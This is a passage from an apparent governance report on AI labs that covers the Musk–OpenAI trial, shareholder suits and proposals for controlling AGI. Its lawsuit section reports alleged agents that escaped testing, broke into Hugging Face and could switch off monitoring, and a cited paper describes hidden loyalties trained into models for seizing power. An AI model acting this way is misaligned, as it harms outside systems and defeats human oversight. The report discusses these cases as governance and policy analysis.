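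Meta has no counterpart to Anthropic's trust, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes through special shares. On 21 October 2026 the company announced that it would give shareholders one new non-voting share for each share they owned. Someone with 100 shares carrying ten votes each would get 100 non-voting shares. She could sell all the new shares, halving her financial stake, and keep her 1,000 votes. Zuckerberg could do the same on a much larger scale. A shareholder challenged the plan in court within a week, though Legal 500 expects Meta to have a stronger defence than a company whose founders are trying to gain control they don't already have.

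xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a status similar to Anthropic's. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given it up by May 2024, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI, and its June 2026 listing left power concentrated with him. The episode shows how little the legal form is worth when one person can drop it. At Anthropic, the same change would normally need the approval of a board with a trust-appointed majority as well as the founders' votes.

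| Lab | Who appoints the board? | Who can block a release? | Who can change the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Management, the board, or the Foundation's safety committee | The Foundation must approve major changes; it can give up its own control after notifying California's attorney general |
| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven directors; the founders normally decide the other three | Management or the board; the trust only by replacing directors | Usually the board and the founders together; separate rules protect the trust |
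| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders elect the parent company's board | DeepMind's management or Alphabet | Alphabet |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his majority of the votes | Management or the board | Zuckerberg and the board, subject to lawsuits |
| xAI | SpaceX, which Musk controls | Management or SpaceX | SpaceX |

Of the five labs, only OpenAI has a body above the company with a direct right to halt a release, though in late 2025 many of its members also sat on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of management but have no such right. They could protect the public better if Anthropic let them delay a release for, say, 60 days, which would be long enough to question the safety team and, if necessary, start replacing directors.

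## Can anyone enforce a lab's mission?

Humanity can't sue a lab that breaks its promise to benefit everyone, so someone else has to sue on its behalf. The main candidates are donors, state attorneys general and shareholders. A donor has taken OpenAI to trial and California has sued it, but no court has yet decided whether OpenAI has kept to its mission.

### A donor sues

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sued it in 2024. Three of his claims went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026:

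- **Breach of charitable trust.** Musk claimed that he gave the money for a nonprofit that would build open-source AI for everyone, and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman broke this condition by moving OpenAI's staff and intellectual property into a for-profit company.
- **Unjust enrichment.** He claimed that the two men had made themselves rich at the charity's expense.
- **Aiding and abetting.** He claimed that Microsoft had knowingly helped them to breach the trust.

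Musk wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and send $150 billion to a charitable trust, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The sum was almost 4,000 times what he had donated. None of it would have gone to him, so he was in effect asking to enforce the mission on the public's behalf.

#### The evidence

The trust claim depended on whether Musk had given his money on specific enough terms. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes his best evidence, a set of messages from 2015. Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, and Musk replied that they had to discuss governance first, because he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it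 widely. The messages show that Musk cared about the terms, but nobody seems to have written down what would count as the wrong direction.

Musk had more evidence for his claim of enrichment. Brockman had obtained a $30 billion stake in the for-profit. Altman ran both the nonprofit and the for-profit while he held more than $1.65 billion in companies such as Helion Energy and Cerebras, which later signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. Musk's lawyers also used the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 as evidence of dishonesty. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, told jurors in his closing argument that if they didn't believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win", Cai and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

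OpenAI's lawyers answered that the donations were too loosely worded to create a trust, and that OpenAI had spent them long ago. They portrayed Musk as a competitor who resented failing to get control of the company, and the founders' 2017 emails give that account some support. They also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the for-profit was worth roughly $200 billion, which made it one of the best-funded charities in the world. That is a good answer to the charge that Altman and Brockman left the charity poor, but a much weaker one to the charge that they changed its purpose.

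#### The verdict

On 18 May nine jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers didn't have to follow it, but she accepted it immediately and dismissed all the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

Musk's claims were too late if the harm came before August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he realised what had happened only in late 2022, because of Microsoft's $10 billion deal. That date would have been late enough for all three claims. But the jury's conclusion isn't very surprising, because OpenAI had publicly created its for-profit arm and taken Microsoft's first $1 billion in 2019, and in 2020 it sold access to its GPT-3 model while keeping the inner workings secret.

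The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission, whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, or whether his own attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him. Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". That roughly describes the ruling, but legal deadlines have a purpose. By 2026 many investors and employees had relied for years on the structure he wanted to unwind.

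*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, by two law professors (Murray and Andhov, 2026), argues that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules of nonprofits. The problem goes beyond Musk's delay. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit still controlled everything and that investors' profits were capped, so nothing had gone wrong yet. A donor who waits until the harm is obvious may miss the deadline to sue. OpenAI changed in steps over several years, and no single step made it clear that a donor should sue.

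Even a verdict for Musk would have established only what Altman and Brockman owed to the charity's donors, a much narrower question than whether OpenAI's technology benefits humanity. Protesters gathered outside the courthouse daily with signs about stopping AI, but Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly kept the lawyers from presenting evidence about AI safety. She told them that a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI damaging humanity, but that this wasn't it. She also called the trial a "gigantic irony" because Musk was building his own for-profit AI company.

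#### The appeal

Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk should have known about the harm is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings. Murray and Andhov expect the appeals court to consider only a narrow question about timing.

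It isn't clear how far the charity appeal has got. Musk's company xAI took a separate case against OpenAI, over trade secrets about data centres, to the Ninth Circuit in the summer of 2026. IBTimes Australia describes that case as under way, but says only that Musk has vowed to file the charity appeal.

The lawsuit failed, but it made public many of the founders' emails and Zico Kolter's testimony about the safety committee. OpenAI had not volunteered much of this.

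### What an attorney general can do

An attorney general can sue a charity without having donated to it. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, a coalition that includes the foundation wanted Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to other nonprofits. The coalition valued those assets at more than $300 billion.

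Bonta instead negotiated the 2025 memorandum that left the nonprofit in control. In a law review article on corporate structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, Weiss (2026) asks when public authorities should stop a company from weakening them. The memorandum is the best example so far of an authority doing so.

Bonta stayed out of Musk's case, however. Early in 2025 he asked the judge to dismiss him from it, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). One of his grounds was the Eleventh Amendment, which protects states from many lawsuits in federal court, so we can't infer from the request what he thought of Musk's argument. But a competitor brought the dispute about a charity's purpose to the jury, and the official responsible for protecting charities might have been a more credible plaintiff.

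### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Neither of his two claims is based on charity law.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models and that it let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as polluting a river. Bonta argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any social value in unsafe testing.

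The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with models, and that it used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI for weeks ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and realised it had lost control of them only after Hugging Face reported the attack.

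Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) clarifies that these are occasions when OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents in testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The incidents vary in seriousness. In one alleged incident in June, OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

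#### Why not charity law?

Bonta hasn't explained his choice publicly, but one likely reason is that these claims are easier to prove. To show that OpenAI's directors broke the 2025 rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, he would need evidence of what they were thinking, or at least evidence that they knew about the tests. Under nuisance law, he can focus on what OpenAI did and how dangerous that was.

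The claim about misleading statements is also easier to test than the mission. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. A court can compare that assurance with records of who was watching the agents in July, but it has no comparable way to check whether AGI "benefits all of humanity". More specific promises are easier to enforce, which unfortunately gives labs a reason to keep theirs vague.

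Other states have taken a similar route. Florida was the first to sue OpenAI, and its ten counts cover deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective products, misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The suit also names Altman personally. By November at least eight states had sued over harm that they attribute to ChatGPT, such as dangerous medical advice. These claims may make OpenAI safer, but they don't enforce its mission, since a state could bring similar claims against a lab that had made no promises.

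#### What California wants

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, and give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation he proves.

The size of the penalty would depend almost entirely on how the court counted violations. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $400,000 every five minutes. If the court instead counted one violation for each person who had relied on a misleading statement, and there were a million such people, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

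Recovering profits would be difficult, since OpenAI is losing money and its gain from one badly monitored test is hard to measure. The court order matters most, because a judge could require OpenAI to monitor its agents properly and hold the company in contempt if it didn't.

Suing the Foundation is complicated because any penalty it paid would come out of charitable assets, which are supposed to benefit the public and which Bonta is responsible for protecting. Naming it as a defendant still makes some sense, because it is supposed to oversee the company's safety. A court order against both would make it harder for either to blame the other.

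#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a way to identify agents that act against the company's instructions or goals (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

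The complaint about being singled out has some force, because Anthropic's and Meta's models have also broken into other organisations' systems. But competitors' carelessness isn't a defence to a charge of careless testing. Bonta also disputes that OpenAI has been open. His office told reporters that the company hadn't answered its detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

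A better objection is that the suit could discourage labs from being open about risks. The figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI, as does the report Bonta cites that its agents could switch off monitoring. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that he uses the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that it knew the risks. If a lab's honest warnings end up in a complaint against it, its lawyers may advise it to warn people less. Laws that require labs to report incidents would reduce this problem, because silence would also be risky.

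No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

#### How far can a state go?

An attorney general is an elected politician with other concerns, including the state's economy. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. That didn't stop Bonta, California's attorney general, from suing OpenAI, but it might affect how much he would ask for in a settlement, since few Californian officials would want to drive the company out of the state.

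Congress could also take some of these powers away. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the leaked text, states would lose the power to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, even by court order. They also couldn't require labs to publish safety plans or report incidents. The federal government could stop training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and a federal court in Washington agreed, and each order would expire after 45 days.

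This draft would remove powers that states could use now and replace them with one that sounds very hard to use in an emergency. There are reasonable arguments for one national rule instead of fifty, and the draft may change a lot before anyone introduces it, but a lab that tells the public it wants oversight should be willing to defend this text in public.

### Shareholders

If the directors of a Delaware PBC such as Anthropic or OpenAI Group neglect their balancing duty, only shareholders can sue, not the other people the company affects. Under section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, a stake worth $2 million is enough, even if it is less than 2%.

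For companies of this size, the difference is enormous.

| Company and valuation | 2% stake | Enough once listed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at $852 billion (May 2026) | About $17 billion | $2 million |
| OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | $25 billion | $2 million |
| Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (offer price) | $30 billion | $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at $83 |

OpenAI is still private, so the 2% rule applies. At the May valuation, about 1,700 employees with $10 million of shares each would have had to sue together to reach 2%. The two largest shareholders, the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft, could each sue alone, but neither is likely to, because the Foundation already controls OpenAI Group's board and Microsoft benefits when OpenAI makes money.

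When Anthropic listed on 19 November, the shareholding needed to bring a case fell to $2 million. A well-organised campaign could now bring one by gathering two thousand people with $1,000 of shares each.

#### Why those who can sue seldom want to

Suppose a lab worth $852 billion is neglecting its public purpose, and a successful lawsuit would force it to delay a product and cut its value by 1%. A shareholder with a 2% stake would lose about $170 million if she won, and she would benefit no more from a safer product than people who own no shares. An investor with a $2 million stake would lose only $20,000 in share value, but would probably spend far more than that on lawyers.

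Suing over the public purpose is therefore a bad investment however large the shareholder's stake, and the people most likely to sue are those who bought shares in order to do so. An advocacy group could hold $2 million of Anthropic stock to qualify to sue, but its case would still be difficult because a court would probably defer to the directors.

The lower threshold also helps investors who think the board cares too much about the mission. They could sue because the balancing duty includes shareholders' financial interests. They would have a financial reason to do so, and at Anthropic they can't outvote the founders, so a lawsuit might look attractive. Listing could easily lead to more lawsuits challenging a lab's caution than demanding it.

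#### Securities law

In *Coming Soon*, the announcement of her study for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) suggests that going public creates other ways to hold labs to their word. She points to shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies.

Suppose Anthropic falsely told investors that outside experts tested every model before release. If its shares fell when the truth came out, investors who had relied on the statement could sue for their losses, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could investigate. They would have to prove only that Anthropic had misled investors about something important, not that it had failed humanity. This makes securities law a more practical tool than the balancing duty, and shareholders have a financial reason to use it.

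One drawback is that any damages would go to investors, even if the untested model had hurt somebody else. Another is that a company can protect itself by promising less, as Anthropic did in its prospectus.

Shareholder activism is likely to be weaker still. Shareholders can propose resolutions at annual meetings and embarrass directors with awkward questions, but Anthropic's founders can outvote them.

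### Employees and critics

Lawsuits take years, and a lab can train several generations of models in that time. Wiblin argues that staff, journalists and advocates can respond much faster. Labs compete for a small number of researchers, so they fear their employees will decide they work for the bad guys. He thinks this pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort people have put into it.

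A mission helps a lab recruit, which gives employees some leverage if the lab neglects it. They can leave for a competitor and tell others in the field why. Variant's *AI Governance* gives the example of Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's safety team. He resigned in 2024, complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic.

A stronger sign of this pressure came in late 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Dario Amodei partly confirmed this, writing that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. It isn't known how much the employees influenced that decision.

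Employees are unreliable enforcers. In 2023, OpenAI's staff brought Altman back by threatening to resign. Employees also own shares, so they have some of the same temptations as other investors. An employee who sees a dangerous test can report it sooner than any regulator could, but nobody can require her to.

### Do labs always choose the money?

Lévesque, whose full study appeared on 19 November 2026, makes the most sweeping claim about this. She compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies have done. The comparison is sensible because the structures differ, so if structure mattered much, the companies' conduct should differ too.

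She finds little difference between the three, which all resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". She attributes this to the cost of training and running AI, which is so high that every lab has to keep investors happy, whatever its legal form. She expects listing on the stock market to make this worse.

The more modest version of her conclusion, that structure alone doesn't make a lab keep its promises, is well supported. OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023 and then reinstated him, and the board that replaced it planned to give up control.

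The claim that financial interests always prevail is much harder to defend. The delays that OpenAI's safety committee imposed on two models appear to be exceptions, as does the slowdown in Astra's training. Anthropic's six-week delay appears to be another, although Amodei disclosed it after Lévesque's study came out. Lévesque could answer that caution is sometimes good business, because a disaster would drive away a lab's customers and invite lawsuits. That may be right, but if every cautious decision is counted as financially motivated, no evidence could count against the claim.

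The same difficulty affects the labs' calls for regulation. On 30 November Amodei proposed that Congress require independent audits and give the government authority to block training or releases. The proposal looks like a request for limits on Anthropic's own profits. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called it "regulatory capture", because large labs can afford the cost of compliance and small competitors can't. Variant makes a related point, that acting on the mission is easy when doing so also makes money. Anthropic could be motivated by both its mission and profit, and the proposal costs it nothing unless it becomes law.

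Three companies are also a small sample, and an unusual one, because all of them raised or had access to enormous amounts of capital. A lab that refused to compromise with investors might have run out of money years ago and so be missing from a study of leading labs. The comparison also can't separate the effects of legal structure from those of other differences, such as who runs each company or what it sells. Outsiders hear about products that a lab rushed out much more often than about ones it quietly dropped.

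A stronger test would start with decisions in which the lab's mission clearly conflicted with making money, estimate the cost of each option, and count how often the lab gave up a substantial profit. Most of this information is still private, though listing on a stock exchange should make some of it public.

Her explanation makes a testable prediction. If labs abandon their missions because they need investors' money, Anthropic should find it easier than OpenAI to hold back a profitable model, at least until the bills for its computing commitments arrive, because its losses are much smaller relative to its revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, whereas OpenAI lost more than its entire revenue in the third quarter alone.

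## Should private companies control AGI at all?

Donors, states and shareholders have all had trouble holding labs to their missions, so some critics don't want private companies to control AGI. They disagree about whether control should go to a national government, an international body, the public or, for now, nobody. Others would keep companies in charge but give outsiders more power over them.

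### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most serious argument against company control, one that would hold even if labs cared nothing for profit. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. A general who overthrows a government needs soldiers to obey him and officials to keep the electricity on. Any of them can refuse, but he would no longer need their cooperation if AI could do their jobs.

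Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that openly obey him. Someone at a lab could train a hidden loyalty into its models, and armies and ministries would then use them without knowing about it. Or a lab's leaders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and planning a takeover.

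This is a forecast, and in 2026 the US government was stronger than any lab. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. But a government that relied on a lab's models for its own defence would find it much harder to switch them off. A strong government also offers no protection if the person seizing power runs it, so a good answer has to restrain presidents as well as chief executives.

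### Companies under outside checks

The best argument for leaving companies in charge is that they already have the staff and computers, and that it would be harder for one person to take control of several competing labs than of a single project. If companies stay in charge, outsiders would need to see what the labs are doing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, from groups such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators by the end of November.

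The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed a one-page accord that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a light regulatory approach. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also sets up no common auditor or single way of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so a company unhappy with its auditor could presumably look for another.

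In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government authorise several private bodies to certify labs that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified labs would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. If a criminal used a certified lab's chatbot to attack a hospital, for example, the hospital couldn't sue the lab over the criminal's conduct. A lab that expected $200 million a year in such claims would accept considerable oversight to avoid them.

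Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competing bodies would find out which methods work. Labs might choose the most lenient body, but Ball anticipates this and includes safeguards, including government oversight of the certifiers. The protection also covers only misuse by users, so it would have given OpenAI little extra reason to prevent its own agents from attacking Hugging Face, as they did during a test.

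In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. Amodei can reply that he wants governments to require evaluators at every lab, including his own. That answers the objection to self-policing only if the evaluators can act when a lab ignores them.

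### The power to say no

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank doesn't pay its supervisor directly, and the supervisor can move from asking questions to issuing warnings, then orders, and can ultimately freeze a product. An evaluator with a desk and permission to publish has neither that pay arrangement nor those powers.

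They would have every lab answer three questions in public:

1. Which person inside the lab has the authority to stop a system, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what powers do they have if they think it is wrong?
3. What will the lab do if AI starts producing new AI too quickly for people to review?

An answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stopping procedure that someone has used or tested. A lab that has never stopped anything may say so. The labs' existing arrangements only partly meet this demanding standard.

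If asked who inside the company could stop it, OpenAI could give a fairly good answer by naming Zico Kolter, whose safety committee has formally asked for two delays, though OpenAI would still have to publish when and why the committee asked. It is harder to say who could stop a lab from outside, and Rosenbacke and colleagues knew of no lab that had explained this.

On speed, Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Labs would also state in advance which checks they must complete before the next step. They argue that a review can't change much if it arrives after the next model is running. For example, if a lab finishes a new model every 120 days and one team reviews them in turn, taking 180 days each, the team will finish with the third model on day 660, 60 days after the fifth is ready.

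They don't claim that these two numbers measure safety, since a long review can be a bad one. The Hugging Face attack supports their worry about delay. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July, so access alone would not have been enough.

A single lab could start publishing its answers next week without anyone's permission. Giving outsiders the power to stop a lab's work would require a contract, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a lab facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad. They think only a law would make that power last. They also expect customers and investors to favour labs that answer well, which is plausible for a hospital that must defend its decisions, but less so for someone choosing a chatbot. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions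 and so have an interest in the idea, which they disclose.

### A national government

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would and should take over the development of superintelligence, because no start-up could handle it. Later that year the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. OpenAI's founders had considered a similar idea in 2017, when Greg Brockman's plan ended with a possible "government project".

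Under the strongest version of this proposal, the state would pool the labs' researchers and computers in one secure programme, with companies working as contractors. This would end the race between American labs, which no voluntary agreement can guarantee. It would also better protect the models from foreign spies. Above all, voters can replace a government but not Anthropic's founders or the OpenAI Foundation's directors. If AGI will decide who wins wars, leaving it with companies seems as odd as leaving nuclear weapons with them.

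The main objection to a state AGI project is that the government could abuse its power. A government already has an army, police and tax officials, and their ability to refuse illegal orders is part of what restrains it. A state project would give the head of state the means to replace them and a reason to keep the project secret from legislators and judges who might object. Voters, who are supposed to control the project, would know very little about it.

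Defenders can answer that constitutions deal with this problem by dividing power. Congress could control the budget, a court could approve certain uses, and independent engineers could check the models for hidden loyalties. The models could also refuse to help anyone break the law. This is a reasonable design, but it would need to be in place before the project succeeded, and secrecy and haste make that harder. These checks would also make the state project much less like the Manhattan Project, which most members of Congress knew nothing about.

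A state project might also make the international race worse. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage. He also asks why anyone assumes the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make every other kind of strength irrelevant.

A government can direct companies without owning their models, as one did when it held back Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases. This keeps several labs and gives an elected government the last word. It seems a better form of national control than ownership, though an official who can stop a model for safety could also use the threat to win favours. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that governments increasingly depend on the companies they would have to restrain.

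### An international body

People who fear control by either a company or a single government may want several countries to share it. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else. The same year Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested something closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Labs would keep their models, but an international authority would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power.

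A shared laboratory would remove the reason to race, because no member could win alone. But it would put all the most capable AI in one place, so members would have to prevent its director or host country from taking it over. Licensing avoids this concentration but leaves more projects to inspect.

Both depend on the United States and China being able to check each other. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this with the test-ban treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them reliably from a distance. Amodei's essay models a limit on self-improving AI on SALT, the agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

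For example, suppose secretly breaking an agreement would raise a country's chance of winning the race by 30 percentage points, and winning is worth 100. The country would gain 30 on average. But breaking the agreement also adds a 10-point chance of catastrophe, so it is worthwhile only if the country thinks a catastrophe would do it less than 300 worth of harm. If inspectors have an even chance of catching the country early, and getting caught brings sanctions that do 40 worth of harm, its average gain falls to 15, which is less than its average penalty of 20. Cheating is then not worthwhile even for a country that sees no risk of catastrophe.

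An agreement can therefore rest on inspection or on fear of losing control of AI. The New Indian Express discusses a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a country that is behind keeps racing until this fear grows, even if it gets fewer chips. On this view, Amodei's essay puts too much weight on export controls and too little on showing Beijing evidence of the danger.

Supporters of international control can argue that inspectors could track specialised AI chips and check how owners use them, since only a few companies make them. There is a precedent for such intrusive inspection. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors onto each other's missile sites. Counting chips could help enforce a cap on computing power more than a limit on how fast AI improves, because it would expose a huge secret training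 run more easily than a new method.

The political prospects for a slowdown looked poor in autumn 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected one because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The US and China did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei's plan has four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. It makes sense to build a reporting channel before any of them.

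### Everyone

If the danger is that a few people will control AGI, the most direct remedy is to give it to everyone, as OpenAI originally proposed. When it launched in 2015, Musk said the best defence against misuse of AI was to get it to as many people as possible, so that no small group had superpowers. Mark Zuckerberg argued similarly for publishing models openly in 2024, and Altman still promised to resist the concentration of power in his 2026 principles.

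But Musk and Altman now propose different mechanisms. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the numbers that make the model work, so anyone with enough computers can run a copy and nobody can take it back. With *broad access*, millions of people use a model that stays on the company's machines. OpenAI relies mainly on broad access for its best models. Broad access spreads the benefits but does little to disperse control, because the company can still withdraw the model, change it or keep a better one for itself.

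Open weights do disperse control, but they also make misuse harder to prevent. Ball explains that people with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often cheaply, and that developers usually can't monitor how others use it. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a year later, the developer can't recall the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a supervisor would have no company to work inside.

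The usual reply is that defenders get the model too. This argument works well for software, where a company can use AI to find and repair its own flaws before criminals find them. It works less well for biology, because one person could release a pathogen in a day and a vaccine takes much longer to reach everyone. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of the most capable open models probably outweighed their extra risks, but that this balance could change with later models. The 2026 attacks make such a change more likely for models that are good at hacking.

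Open weights also equalise power less than they seem to. A company that can run ten million copies of a model has much more power than a citizen who can run only one, so dispersing AGI would require spreading the computers as well.

The labs haven't settled on a view. Anthropic has warned that people could use AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and also says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Willison.

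### Nobody, for now

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks all these proposals for sharing AGI wrongly assume that someone could control it. He describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow systems with one or two of these but forbid those that combine all three at or above top human level. For example, he would allow a program that designs drugs under a scientist's direction, but not one that could run a drug company by itself.

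Governments would first require companies to report how much computing power they use to train and run models. They would then set hard caps, enforced by law and by security features in the chips. Developers of the most dangerous combination would also be strictly liable, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Makers of more limited tools would get some protection. Aguirre would lift the ban only once people had the scientific understanding and the institutions to build such systems safely, and humanity as a whole had decided to.

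The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* is narrower. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the AI Safety Newsletter described it. The prohibition would still let a lab build the AGI that Aguirre would forbid, as long as it stayed short of superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

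Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build AI first and that patients would wait longer for cures. Aguirre answers that a handful of chip-makers can make a ban enforceable, and that powerful tools could provide most of the cures without replacing people. The claim about tools is empirical, and it may prove wrong if the hardest research needs a system that can plan and carry out months of work alone.

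Aguirre's plan for blocking AGI has also become harder to carry out since he proposed it in March 2025, because GPT-6 Astra is already general, very capable and fairly autonomous for short tasks. The caps would now have to either remove existing products or allow them and forbid their successors. A ban on superintelligence doesn't have this problem yet.

Amadori, who works at the campaign group ControlAI, insists that any restriction must apply worldwide and must cover the development of powerful AI, not only its release. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for covering development, since the harm came from models in testing.

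### Which answer guards against a seizure of power?

| Who controls AGI | Protection against a lab's leaders | Protection against a head of state |
|---|---|---|
| Companies under outside checks | Good if outsiders can inspect training and stop a model; weak if they can only report | Some, while several labs can refuse to cooperate |
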